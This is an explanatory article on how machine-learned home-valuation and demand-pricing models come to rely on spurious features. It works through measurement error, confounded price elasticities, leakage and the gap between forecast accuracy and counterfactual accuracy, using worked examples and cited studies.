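# How machine-learned pricing models come to rely on spurious features, and why their users miss it

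## What is a spurious feature, and how does a pricing model come to rely on one?

A machine-learned pricing model is a program that uses records of past sales to estimate what something is worth or how much of it will sell at a given price. Home sellers, mortgage lenders, tax assessors and retailers use such models. The inputs, called features, are facts about the item and the circumstances of the sale, such as floor area, location, season and last week's price. Training is the search for the combination of features that best reproduces the outcomes in the records.

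That search doesn't distinguish features that raise prices from those that merely occur alongside high prices. A model can forecast well for years using a feature that has no effect on price, yet still mislead anyone who acts on its output. Statisticians call such a feature spurious. Spurious features matter more in pricing than in pure forecasting because people use the output to decide what to change, such as whether to renovate, offer a discount or raise prices.

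### Valuation models and demand models

A valuation model predicts what an item will sell for. For homes, each training record lists the home's features and its price in one completed sale. The simplest version multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to predict the price. It is fitted by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual prices. A random forest, which is more flexible, averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts homes by a series of yes-or-no questions ("fewer than two bathrooms?").

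A flexible model can come close to memorising its training records, so developers judge it by held-out accuracy, meaning its accuracy on past records that they set aside before training. Accuracy on the training records can be much higher. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) trained several models on 10,000 homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey and tested them on 41,808 others. Their random forest explained 85% of the variance in home values (on a logarithmic scale) in the training sample and 45.5% in the held-out homes. Least squares explained 47% and 42%, respectively.

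A demand model predicts how much will sell at each price. Its records come from shop tills, and one record might hold the price, promotions, season and units sold for one product at one store in one week. *Machine Learning Methods for Demand Estimation* (Bajari, Nekipelov and colleagues, 2016) was early to fit a range of machine-learning methods to this kind of scanner data, and recommended them for their better prediction on new records. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) tests the current generation, which includes large pretrained models for tables and time series.

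With a demand model, the recommendation comes from a second step, in which software runs the model at a range of prices, calculates the profit at each and recommends the most profitable. Suppose a jar of coffee costs the shop $2, and the model predicts 100 sales at $4 and 70 at $5. Profit is $200 at the lower price and $210 at the higher one, so the software recommends $5. The prediction of 70 sales is fragile because nobody has observed what the shop would sell at $5, unless it has charged that price in otherwise identical weeks.

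A valuation model's estimate goes directly to the seller, the lender or the assessor. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes two American data brokers, Cotality and ATTOM, that offer counties both property records and machine-learned valuation models for setting tax assessments. The brokers' data are also used in mortgage finance and private appraisals. Homeowners and store managers usually get a single figure, without seeing the weights behind it.

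### Drivers, proxies and spurious features

A driver is a feature that, when changed on its own, changes the outcome. Floor area drives home prices because extending a house makes it sell for more. A spurious feature moves with the outcome in the data but does not drive it, or does not drive it in the way the model represents. For example, assessors charge expensive homes more property tax, so homes with big tax bills sell for more, and a model that receives the bill may well give it a positive weight. But if the bill on one house went up with nothing else changed, buyers would offer less for that house.

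A spurious feature is often a useful proxy, meaning that it carries information about a price driver that the model's data omits or measures imperfectly. For example, no standard field records how well a previous owner looked after a home, but the agent who writes the listing has walked through it. *Textual analysis in real estate* reports that adding the words of agents' listings to a valuation model cut its pricing error by more than 25%. If a word like "immaculate" goes with a higher price, that is probably because it tracks the condition of the house. Adding the word to a shabby house's listing would raise the model's estimate, but buyers would offer little more.

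In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, and the two move together by luck or because some third thing moves both. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, analysed 65 papers and found that researchers use it for four different complaints: the feature is irrelevant to the task, the correlation breaks down on new data, a human doing the same job would not use the feature, or using it does social harm. A feature may be open to only some of these complaints. For example, a valuation model that used the ethnic make-up of a street might hold up on new sales and still do social harm.

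Bell and Wang conclude that whether a feature is spurious depends less on the data than on what the developer wants the model to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes a similar point. Its running example is a program that sorts photographs of birds into land birds and water birds. The background is spurious if the aim is to classify the bird by its body, but relevant if the aim is to classify it by habitat.

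Whether a pricing model can usefully rely on a proxy depends on what the model is for. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides fairly well from brightness. A harbour master could rely on that model but couldn't use it to change the tide, because brightness has no effect on the sea. Similarly, a lender who wants to know what an existing house would fetch can make good use of a proxy, since the question is what homes with these features tend to sell for. An owner who wants to know what a renovation would add is asking how the price changes when one feature changes and the rest stay the same, and for that question only the features that drive the price matter.

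### A badly measured driver

The most common reason a sensible model puts weight on a proxy is probably that the real driver is in the data but recorded with errors. A small example shows how this happens.

Suppose a home's price depends only on its true size, S. Each variable is a departure from the average home, in units that give S a variance of 1. Price in thousands of dollars is 100 times S, so a home one unit larger than average sells for $100,000 more. The model receives recorded size, X = S + e, and bathrooms, B = S + u, but not S itself. Here e is the error in the record, and u is the extent to which a home has more or fewer bathrooms than its size would suggest. The errors e and u are independent of each other and of S, and each has variance 0.5.

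Each feature then has variance 1.5. The two features have covariance 1, because they share S, and each has covariance 100 with price. Least squares picks the weights that solve

1.5 w_X + w_B = 100

w_X + 1.5 w_B = 100

and the answer is 40 for both. Together the features explain 80% of the variance in price, against 67% for recorded size alone. Bathrooms help because they amount to a second, independent reading of size, and the errors in the two readings partly cancel.

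The prediction 40X + 40B is right on average for existing homes, so people who only value those homes have no reason to complain. But if an owner adds one unit of bathrooms inside the existing walls, the home's true and recorded sizes stay the same. The model's estimate rises by $40,000, while the market price doesn't change. An owner who spends $25,000 on the work because of that estimate loses all of it. The model errs in the other direction on an extension. If an owner adds one unit of floor area and no bathrooms, and the addition is recorded correctly, the estimate rises by $40,000 while the market price rises by $100,000.

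The weight the model gives to bathrooms depends on how inaccurate the recorded sizes are. The table varies the error in recorded size and keeps everything else in the example fixed.

| Error variance in recorded size | Weight on recorded size | Weight on bathrooms | Variance explained, both features | Variance explained, recorded size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 15 | 92% | 91% |
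| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 71% | 33% |

The model gives bathrooms no weight when the driver is recorded perfectly, but when it is recorded poorly, bathrooms get four times the weight of the feature that measures the driver. This is a general property of regression. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) notes that error in one feature tends to distort the weights on correlated features, and that the distortion grows with the error.

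A feature can add little to a model's accuracy and still have a large effect on its estimates. In the second row, bathrooms improve accuracy by barely more than one percentage point, which a developer might dismiss, but the model still adds $15,000 to its estimate for each unit of bathrooms.

Real sales data look something like that second row. Bailey, Lindquist and Rachev (2025), in *Evaluating Factor Contributions for Sold Homes*, fitted a flexible valuation model with ten features to home sales from 2022 to 2024 in Denver, Jacksonville and Phoenix. In all three cities the number of bathrooms correlated with floor area at 0.7 or more. Dropping bathrooms from the model reduced the explained variance, which was between 69% and 77%, by 2.3 percentage points in Denver and about half a point in the other two cities. Bailey and colleagues conclude that bathrooms add little predictive value. That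 is fair as a conclusion about prediction, but it doesn't show how the model's estimate would change if a house gained a bathroom. Real bathrooms surely have some value of their own, unlike those in the example, so the model's weight on them reflects both that value and their role as a proxy for floor area. Sales records don't show how much of the weight comes from each.

The mixture can change a lot depending on which other features the model includes. A textbook chapter, *Extending the Least Squares Algorithm*, fits a house-price model with and without floor area. The weight on bedrooms is not positive when area is included, but when area is removed, each bedroom adds about $13,900 to the predicted price, since more bedrooms then indicate a bigger house.

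More data does not solve this problem when a driver is badly measured. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. A regression that includes the temperature finds no further link between them. Westfall and Yarkoni then replaced the temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, and set the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance that reflects the real temperature, at 0.4. Over 10,000 simulated summers of 120 days each, ice cream sales were a significant predictor of drowning 92% of the time, even with perceived heat in the model.

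Larger samples made such false findings more frequent. In one setting, with 30,000 records, weak correlations of 0.2 and a respectable reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 25%, although the test is designed to keep it at 5%. At a reliability of 0.4, it was 76%. The worked example shows why. Least squares converges to the weight of 40 on bathrooms as the number of sales grows, so a larger sample would not remove it.

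When the two features can differ in reliability, the false association gets stronger as the measure of the true cause gets worse, as the weight on bathrooms does in the table. Westfall and Yarkoni reported instead that a moderately reliable measure of the true cause does more damage than a very unreliable one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced that result to an assumption that both features are equally unreliable.

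Errors in recorded sale prices can produce spurious features, just as errors in size can. Smith and colleagues compared the two brokers' data with official records for Cook County, Illinois, for 2018 to 2021. The comparison missed some single-family houses because a broker had filed them as another type of property. Among the sales that matched, the broker's price was off by more than 5% in 1–2% of cases, and the errors ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Half of ATTOM's wrong prices were two thirds of the true price. The likely cause is that brokers who lack a sale price calculate it from the local transfer tax, and sometimes use the wrong town's rate or mistake one party's share of the tax for the other's. If the wrong prices cluster in one town, a model will learn a discount for that town that no buyer received.

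### Confounders and leakage

A confounder is something that affects both the price charged and the amount sold. The standard example is a holiday, which brings in more shoppers and also leads the shop to change its prices. The model can account for the holiday if the records mark it. Otherwise, as Hong and colleagues explain, the model attributes part of the holiday's effect to the price. Price is a feature that does drive sales, but not in the way the model assumes.

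Leakage is the presence in the training or test data of information that will be missing when the model is used. For example, transfer tax is a fixed percentage of the sale price in many places, so a valuation model that received the tax as a feature could recover the price by division. The model would look very accurate on any set of past sales, including held-out ones, but it could not use this method on a home that has not sold yet, because the tax would not be known. A leak can also be less blatant, as with the asking price that an agent sets, which helps predict the sale price but does not determine it. According to *GenZ* (2025), the asking price is the reason that the Zestimate, the home valuation on the property site Zillow, is much better for homes on the market than for others.

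*Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) reviews several ways leakage can happen. One is including a feature that stands in for the correct output, as the tax does. Another is splitting the records at random, which means the model trains on some sales that came after the ones in the test set. Those later sales can contain information about the earlier ones. A third is choosing features on the full dataset before splitting it, so that the test records have already influenced the model. A survey the paper cites found leakage in more than 290 papers across 17 scientific fields.

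### Chance correlation among many features

A feature with no connection to price will still show some correlation with it in any finite set of records. The typical size is one over the square root of the number of records, so about 0.1 with 100 sales and 0.01 with 10,000. This is harmless for one feature, but a developer who tries 1,000 unrelated features on 100 sales can expect the strongest correlation to be about 0.3, which looks like a real relationship.

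Feature selection methods reduce this risk but don't remove it. The best known is the LASSO, a form of least squares with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. *Stability Selection* (2008) describes a test on a genetic dataset with 4,088 features. The experimenters shuffled all but six of the features across the samples, which destroyed any real link between the shuffled features and the outcome. They then set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, a standard procedure that repeatedly holds out part of the training data to test the model. The resulting model kept 14 of the shuffled features.

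The order in which the LASSO selects features is also a poor guide to their importance. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a toy experiment in which the second and third features swapped places in roughly 20% of the runs, even with only three independent features, no noise and 1,000 records per run. The same paper cites earlier work in which step-by-step selection methods picked their first spurious feature surprisingly early, even when the real effects were strong. The listing-text model described above used the LASSO and its variants to choose from a large number of words and phrases, so some of the words it chose may reflect the condition of the house and others only chance patterns in the sample.

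Neural networks have the same weakness. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) reports an experiment in which a network was trained with an artificial feature that tracked the target in the training data but was pure noise in the validation data. The network's dependence on this feature rose quickly during training. The network also began to combine it with one of the genuine features, which, according to the paper, can disrupt the learning of real relationships. The planted correlation was much stronger than chance would usually produce, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens once such a feature is present than of how often one occurs.

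### Why training rewards spurious features

Least squares has a formula for the weight on any single feature. For bathrooms in the worked example it is

w_B = cov(price, B′) / var(B′)

where B′ is the part of the bathroom count that recorded size does not predict. In the example B′ has variance 0.83 and covariance 33.3 with price, which gives the 40 again. The formula contains nothing about causes. Whatever is left of a feature after the others have had their say, if it still moves with price in the training records, earns a weight.

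Errors in the size record leave some variation in price that the number of bathrooms helps explain, so a model gives bathrooms weight. Similarly, when a holiday goes unrecorded, the price charged can account for some of its effect. The sale price can be worked out directly from a transfer tax bill, and other features get weight only because they happen to correlate with the outcome in the data. These chance correlations shrink as records accumulate, but the other three kinds persist as long as the new records come from the same sources and the same sellers. A bigger dataset is therefore a good remedy for chance correlations but can create false confidence about the rest.

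The same principle applies to more flexible models, but without the simple formula. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a training task specifies the right answers but not how to reach them. It lists two conditions that push a model towards a spurious feature: the feature is easier to learn than the relevant one, or it is less noisy. The second condition holds in the last row of the table, where the number of bathrooms tracks true size better than the size record does.

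A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes. Reliance depends only on the model, while whether the feature is a driver depends on the market. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) suggests one way to measure reliance: keep the spurious part of an input, replace the core part with another input's, and see how closely the output still follows the original label. In the example, each home keeps its own bathroom count but is given another home's recorded size. The covariance between estimate and price drops from 8,000 to 4,000, so half of the original covariance comes from the bathroom count, which has no effect on price.

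Developers add penalties on complexity to prevent overfitting, but these can make the choice of feature more arbitrary. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) shows that the LASSO tends to keep one feature from a closely correlated group and discard the others. This is fine for prediction, where the same paper argues that a proxy with little noise is a better choice than a weaker feature that is a direct measurement.

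Mullainathan and Spiess showed in 2017 what this does to a house-price model. They randomly split their housing survey sample into ten parts of about 5,000 homes and fitted the LASSO to each, with 150 features available. Their online appendix explains that they held the penalty fixed so that any differences would come from the homes rather than the tuning. Each model left more than half of the features unused, and a feature that one model used was often absent from another, with few stable patterns across the ten. Yet all ten models explained roughly the same share of the variance.

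The number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information, so a model can reach nearly the same predictions with either, and which one it keeps depends on chance variation in the sample. The LASSO model that Mullainathan and Spiess fitted to their main training sample did not use the number of dining rooms. They warn against concluding from this that dining rooms do not matter to buyers. By the same reasoning, the model's use of a feature does not show that the feature matters to buyers.

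## How does a misleading correlation become a wrong price?

Price itself is the feature most likely to mislead a demand model. The model can badly misjudge how much price affects sales, and sometimes even get the direction wrong, because sellers don't choose prices at random. Hotels, for example, charge more on dates when they expect to be full, so their records show high prices and high sales together.

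### Observing a price and setting one

Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, uses hotels to distinguish two similar-sounding questions. Suppose a hotel chain wants to estimate its competitors' private occupancy rates from their public prices. A high price is good evidence of a full hotel, so a model trained on past prices and occupancy would do this well. Now suppose the chain wants to know how raising all its prices by 5% would affect its own occupancy. The same model would make the implausible prediction that more guests would come.

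A forecasting model estimates E[q | p], the expected sales q when someone observes the price p. A seller who is choosing a price needs E[q | do(p)], the expected sales when someone sets the price to p and changes nothing else. If you see a hotel room listed at $250, you can guess that an event such as a trade fair has raised demand, but charging $250 on a quiet Tuesday won't create that demand.

The two quantities are equal if the seller's past prices had nothing to do with demand, or if the model's features include every demand condition that influenced those prices. Otherwise they differ, and Hong and colleagues give a simple case in which the difference has a formula. Let

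log q = β log p + ξ + ε

log p = −δξ + ν

where every variable is a departure from its average. Here β is the true price elasticity, the percentage change in sales caused by a 1% change in price. The term ξ stands for demand conditions that the seller reacts to but the records omit, such as the trade fair, and δ is the strength of that reaction. The price also moves for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a change in costs, and ν stands for those. The last term, ε, is random variation in sales.

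Least squares estimates the elasticity as the covariance of log q and log p, divided by the variance of log p. The first equation makes this β plus cov(ξ, log p)/Var(log p), and the second makes that covariance −δVar(ξ). So

fitted elasticity = β − δ Var(ξ)/Var(log p)

If δ is positive, the seller cuts prices when demand is high, like a shop that discounts before a holiday. The model then attributes sales to the discount that the holiday caused, so it overestimates how much buyers care about price and recommends too low a price.

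A hotel has a negative δ because it raises prices when demand is high. Strong demand on busy dates hides some of the sales lost to high prices, so the model underestimates how sensitive buyers are to price and recommends too high a price. If the distortion is larger than the elasticity, the fitted slope turns positive, and the model predicts that higher prices will increase sales. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2026) warn in *From Confounding to Learning* that a regression of quantity on price can also slope upwards on food-delivery and ticketing platforms when supply is stable.

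### From a fitted elasticity to a price

Once the software has an elasticity, it can compare a range of prices, as *Modeling Price Elasticity for Occupancy Prediction in Hotel Dynamic Pricing* (2022) proposes for a booking platform. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the most profitable price is the unit cost times e/(e − 1), where the elasticity is −e and e is greater than 1.

In this example, a hotel has a true elasticity of −3 and a cost of $100 per occupied room. Its best price is $100 × 3/2 = $150, which is already its usual price. It raises the price by 0.5% for every 1% of extra demand, so δ = −0.5. Var(ξ) is 0.04, so demand is typically about 20% above or below normal, and Var(ν) is 0.01. The example ignores the limit on the number of rooms, which is the main reason real hotels charge more on busy dates.

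Var(log p) = 0.5² × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.02

fitted elasticity = −3 + 0.5 × 0.04/0.02 = −2

recommended price = $100 × 2/1 = $200

Suppose the hotel sells 100 rooms at $150 and makes $50 on each, for a profit of $5,000. Raising the price to $200 doubles the profit per room to $100. With an elasticity of −2, the model predicts sales of 100 × (150/200)² = 56.25 rooms and a profit of $5,625, which is 12.5% more than before. But buyers respond with an elasticity of −3, so the hotel sells only 100 × (150/200)³ ≈ 42.19 rooms and earns $4,219, which is 15.6% less than before.

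A price of $200 would not seem odd to a manager. If the hotel's prices follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, it has already charged that much on about one night in fifty, mostly on busy nights when rooms sold well. The fitted elasticity has the right sign and a believable size. The model also predicts that the hotel will lose 44% of its bookings, so it appears to account for guests' dislike of higher prices.

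The size of the mistake depends on how the hotel set its past prices. The table keeps the true elasticity, the cost and Var(ξ) fixed. The profit columns compare profit at the recommended price with profit at $150.

| How the hotel set past prices | δ | Var(ν) | Fitted elasticity | Recommended price | Predicted change in profit | Actual change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to demand | 0 | 0.01 | −3.0 | $150 | 0% | 0% |
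| Higher on busy dates, with many unrelated changes | −0.5 | 0.04 | −2.6 | $162.50 | +1.5% | −1.7% |
| Higher on busy dates (the example above) | −0.5 | 0.01 | −2.0 | $200 | +12.5% | −15.6% |
| Higher on busy dates, with few unrelated changes | −0.5 | 0.0025 | −1.4 | $350 | +53% | −61% |
| Lower on busy dates | 0.5 | 0.01 | −4.0 | $133 | +6.8% | −5.1% |

When a hotel's managers carefully and consistently set prices to follow demand, the model can learn very little about the effect of price from their records. It can learn more if prices also change for many unrelated reasons. If Var(ν) were zero, the fitted elasticity would be −1 and predicted profit would keep rising with price without limit, so the software would recommend the highest price it was allowed to.

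The table also shows that understating the response to price costs the hotel more than overstating it. An elasticity that is wrong by 1 costs 15.6% of profit in the first case and 5.1% in the second. *Post-estimation Adjustments in Data-driven Decision-making with Applications in Pricing* (Albert, Biggs and colleagues, 2025) shows the same asymmetry when sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. In its running example, a seller who thinks buyers are half as sensitive to price as they are sets the price so high that nobody buys. A seller who overstates the sensitivity by the same amount loses about 11% of the best possible revenue.

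Albert and colleagues therefore recommend raising the estimated price sensitivity slightly before computing a price. The LASSO does the opposite, because its penalty pulls weights towards zero. But their adjustment deals with random error in an estimate that is nearly right on average, so it would not correct the hotel's −2.

### Dropping a feature that past prices depended on

The missing demand condition ξ can also be a feature that is in the database but that the developer left out of the model. *Causality and Robust Optimization* (Yabe, 2020) gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges more for umbrellas when it rains. Rain raises demand by more than the higher price lowers it, so the records show more umbrellas sold at high prices than at low ones.

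The price already indicates whether it was raining, so the rain feature adds little to the forecast's accuracy. If the shopkeeper set prices by the rain alone, it adds nothing. A feature-selection method therefore drops it, leaving a simple, accurate model in which high prices go with high demand. Software that uses this model to choose prices will raise them, and sales will fall. The choice between the two overlapping features hardly affects the forecasts, but it determines whether the model gets the effect of price right.

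Yabe's remedy is to put back features that don't improve the forecast but did influence past prices. But if the price nearly always followed the rain, the records contain few days when it didn't, so putting rain back makes the model's estimate of the price effect very uncertain. Yabe proves that, under certain assumptions, this extra uncertainty exactly replaces the earlier bias. The seller is better off with the uncertainty because it can be measured, and the software can be set to avoid prices whose results are too uncertain.

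Real hotel records show how much one such feature can matter. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, studies about 60,000 bookings at nine European hotels over 14 months. An outside company recommended a price for every room and date, using bookings, weather, local events, competitors' prices and the hoteliers' own reports of local demand. The hoteliers followed these recommendations closely but with a delay.

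When Garcia and his co-authors left the recommended price out of the model, the estimated effect of price on bookings was often positive or close to zero, even though the model had access to many seasonal features. At the median hotel, each extra euro was associated with 0.15% fewer bookings, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Some hotels had a clearly negative estimate, but it implied that they could profitably take a margin of 100–200% of the price, and any margin above 100% would require the cost of providing a room to be negative.

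With the recommended price included, the median estimate rose to 0.54% fewer bookings per euro. The recommended price summarises what the company knew about demand on each date. Among dates with the same recommendation, much of the remaining difference in price came from when a busy hotelier found time to update it, the kind of variation ν represents. Nobody knows the true effect at these hotels, and the method assumes that the hoteliers had no information about demand that the company lacked. Still, the new estimates are much more consistent with how hotels behave.

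Omitting a feature can also be safe at first and harmful later. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that chooses which item to show each visitor and retrains every night on that day's clicks. At first the system ignored one of the two available features, which did no harm because that feature had not influenced earlier choices. The developers then added the feature for a day and removed it to save engineering work. The training procedure was now the same as before, but the records came from a day when the feature had influenced what visitors saw. The new model picked the wrong items for some visitors, and the click rate dropped.

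In the simulation, the click rate recovered a day later, once the affected records had dropped out of the training data. A demand model usually trains on months or years of sales, so a retailer who lets the weather influence prices for one summer and then removes it from the model could see the effects for much longer.

### Two models that fit the same sales

No matter how well a model fits the sales data, the price it recommends can be wrong. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) shows this with an invented example about a university shop. The shop buys hoodies for $19 and has charged $20 on half of its days and $28 on the other half. It sold an average of 10/9 hoodies a day at $20 and 1/9 at $28. The shop has so many records that sampling error is not a concern.

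Two consultants, Alice and Bob, each build a demand model. Alice assumes that the average sales at each price show what the shop would sell if it charged that price every day. The daily profit would then be $1 × 10/9 = $1.11 at $20 and $9 × 1/9 = $1.00 at $28, so she recommends $20. Bob's model reproduces the records just as exactly, but it predicts that the shop would sell 16/15 hoodies a day if it always charged $20 and 5/33 if it always charged $28. The daily profits would then be $1.07 and $1.36, so he recommends $28.

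Alice and Bob disagree only about sales that never took place, such as what the shop would have sold at $28 on the days when it charged $20. Alice assumes that those days were like any others, while Bob assumes that demand was stronger on them. More records of price and sales, however many, would not show who is right, and neither would the usual regression checks, because the data fit a straight line with well-behaved errors under both models.

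One more feature, whether there is a major home game that day, could decide between Alice and Bob. Suppose there is a game on two days in thirty, and the shop tends to cut its price to $20 on those days. Bertsimas and Kallus give a breakdown of sales in which a hoodie priced at $28 always sells on a game day, but only one day in eleven otherwise. Averaged over all days, the chance of a sale at $28 is 14/15 × 1/11 + 1/15 × 1 = 5/33, which is Bob's figure. If games are the only reason that price and demand moved together, Bob is right, and a shop that followed Alice would earn 22% less than it could. If the shop had set its prices without regard to games, Alice would be right.

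Bertsimas and Kallus argue that predictive models can still be useful, because a seller can find a good price even with a wrong demand curve. In their made-up example of six days of hoodie sales, the demand at both possible prices is known for each day. The predictive model expects a daily profit of $3.00 at $28, when the true figure is $1.50. But $28 is the better of the two prices according to both the model and the true demand, so the error doesn't reduce the shop's profit. Where the data can't identify the true curve, a predictive model may be all that a seller can get.

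They also prove limits on how much profit a seller can lose. Suppose true demand falls in a straight line as price rises, and the model's error from confounding is never more than a fraction γ of the market size (the most the seller could sell at any price). The model's price then earns at least 1 − 4γ − 4γ^1.5 − γ² of the best possible profit. That is about 75% when γ is 5% and 46% when γ is 10%. Above roughly 17%, the formula no longer guarantees any profit. Sellers can't normally measure γ from sales records.

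A more useful guarantee holds however large the error is. If average sales are 30% of the market size, for instance, the model's price earns at least 91% of the best possible profit. But the guarantee requires that low prices did not tend to coincide with weak demand. Bertsimas and Kallus think this condition is commonly met, because shops often advertise a product and discount it at the same time. Hotels lower their prices when demand is weak, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

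The defence also relies on a comparison with the best possible price, while a seller is more likely to compare the new price with the current one. In the worked example, the hotel earns 84% of the best possible profit at $200, but it was earning 100% before it took the advice. How often predictive pricing does well enough in practice has to be tested with data, and the paper's own test on car loans gave mixed results.

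### Why the best-looking price disappoints

Choosing the price with the highest predicted profit creates a further problem, even without confounding. Suppose a shop is considering ten prices that would all earn exactly $200. The model's predictions are right on average, but each has an independent random error of about $20. The software picks the highest of the ten predictions, which will be about $231 on average. The shop still earns $200, about $31 less than the average prediction it acted on.

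Every prediction was unbiased, but the software picked the largest, and a prediction is more likely to be the largest if its error is positive. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting, in which a model fits its training records better than new ones. The errors at neighbouring prices on a fitted demand curve are not independent, so the effect for one product is usually smaller than in the example. The effect grows when the software sets many prices at once. In a simulation in *Optimization Beyond Prediction* (2016), the overestimate of gross profit rose steadily with the number of products and passed 15%.

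The prices in that simulation were still close to the best ones, but the seller could no longer forecast profit reliably and so could not judge how risky the new prices were. Confounding is worse because it can also lead to a bad price. In the hotel example, the model understates profit at every price below $150 and overstates it at every price above. The search therefore moves above $150 and stops at a price where predicted profit is a third too high.

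Sellers usually restrict the software to a range of prices. *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* (Inokuma, Ikeda and Takano, 2025) notes that a wide range risks unrealistic prices, while a narrow one misses opportunities. One of its methods for choosing the range draws many random samples from the sales records, computes the best price from each, and sets the limits according to how much those prices vary. The method was tested on simulated sales in which prices were random and unrelated to demand, so noise was the only danger. In the hotel's records, nearly every sample would give an elasticity close to −2, so the method would return a range around $200 that narrowed as more bookings came in.

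## Why do accuracy tests and sales results not show the error?

Held-out records come from the same historical data as the training records, so the same people set the prices in both, for the same reasons. A spurious correlation in the training records therefore also appears in the test records, and a model that uses it gets a better test score.

In the worked example, the hotel's true elasticity is −3, but the model learned −2. Suppose a developer builds a second model with the true elasticity and tests both on held-out nights. On the logarithmic scale, the second model misses by ξ, the unrecorded demand. Leaving aside random variation that neither model can predict, its mean squared error is 0.04, while the first model's is 0.02, so a developer who relies on the test will keep the wrong model. The first model does better because demand tends to be strong on nights with high prices, and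 an elasticity of −2 allows for that.

The ranking reverses if the hotel stops pricing by demand. If its prices varied just as much but at random, the error would be 0.06 for the model with −2 and still 0.04 for the one with −3. A hotel that hands its pricing to software changes how it sets prices, so the old test is a poor guide to how accurate a model will be afterward.

Researchers at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, found a similar reversal in real sales. Their paper, *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023), compares two neural networks that forecast demand. The ordinary one learns the effect of a discount together with everything else. The other first predicts the discount Zalando would normally give, then learns the effect of price from how actual discounts differ from that prediction. The test period was Cyber Week, when discounts are much deeper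 than usual.

With earlier Cyber Weeks in the training data, the ordinary forecaster did better in 2022, with an error of 54.7 against 60.0 for the other model. Schultz and colleagues then replaced those weeks and the weeks next to them with ordinary weeks, so that such deep discounts were unfamiliar to both models. The ordinary forecaster's error rose from 54.7 to 80.0, while the other model's rose only from 60.0 to 61.5. The same thing happened for 2020, but for 2019 the two models were almost level after the replacement.

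That test mixes two problems, since the ordinary model may have done poorly on deep discounts only because its training data contained few of them. A simulation in the same paper used about 4,500 products with known price effects, so the models' errors in estimating those effects could be measured directly. Five models had similar forecast errors under the usual pricing policy, between 10.0 and 11.5, but their errors in the effect of price ranged from 23 to 90.

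### Forecast error and counterfactual error

Hong and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two kinds of accuracy in November 2026. Three of the models they tested, TabPFN, TabICLv2 and TabFM, are tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained neural networks that predict from a set of example records without further training. Chronos-2 does the same for time series. CCPFN is a foundation model pretrained to predict the effects of interventions.

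The study also used two more conventional methods, LightGBM and double machine learning (Double ML). LightGBM builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Double ML is an econometric method that removes what the other features explain and estimates the effect of price from what is left. In this study, it also used instruments, which are variables, such as cost changes, that shift the price and affect sales only through the price.

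The comparison uses two measures:

forecast error = Σ|q̂ − q| / Σq

counterfactual error = Σ q|q̂′/q̂ − q′/q| / Σq′

Here q is sales at the price the shop charged, q′ is what sales would be if that price were 10% higher or lower and all else stayed the same, and hats mark predictions. Suppose a shop sells 100 boxes and would sell 80 if it raised the price by 10%. A model predicts 110 and 99, so its forecast error is 10%. It predicts that the price rise would cut sales by 10%, when the true fall is 20%. Applied to the actual sales of 100, the predicted fall gives 90 boxes instead of 80, a counterfactual error of 10/80, or 12.5%. The counterfactual error compares ratios so that an error in the predicted sales level can't offset an error in the predicted price response.

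The first experiment used 156 weeks of real records from just over 80 stores of Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain, covering 60 kinds of snack crackers and 60 breakfast cereals. Hong and colleagues held out the last 16 weeks. Nobody knows q′ for real sales, so they checked only whether each model predicted lower sales after a 10% price rise. The table gives the share of cases in which it did.

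| Model | Crackers: forecast error | Crackers: share predicting lower sales | Cereals: forecast error | Cereals: share predicting lower sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.368 | 0.834 | 0.499 | 0.942 |
| TabPFN | 0.383 | 0.844 | 0.380 | 0.788 |
| LightGBM | 0.389 | 0.915 | 0.367 | 0.838 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.437 | 0.852 | 0.413 | 0.892 |
| Double ML | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.442 | 1.000 |
| TabFM | 0.484 | 0.844 | 0.494 | 0.869 |

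Chronos-2 forecast cracker sales most accurately but got the direction of the price effect wrong more often than any other model. For cereals, its forecasts were the least accurate, but only Double ML got the direction right more often. TabPFN had the second-lowest forecast error in both categories, yet in more than a fifth of the cereal cases it predicted that a price rise would leave sales unchanged or increase them.

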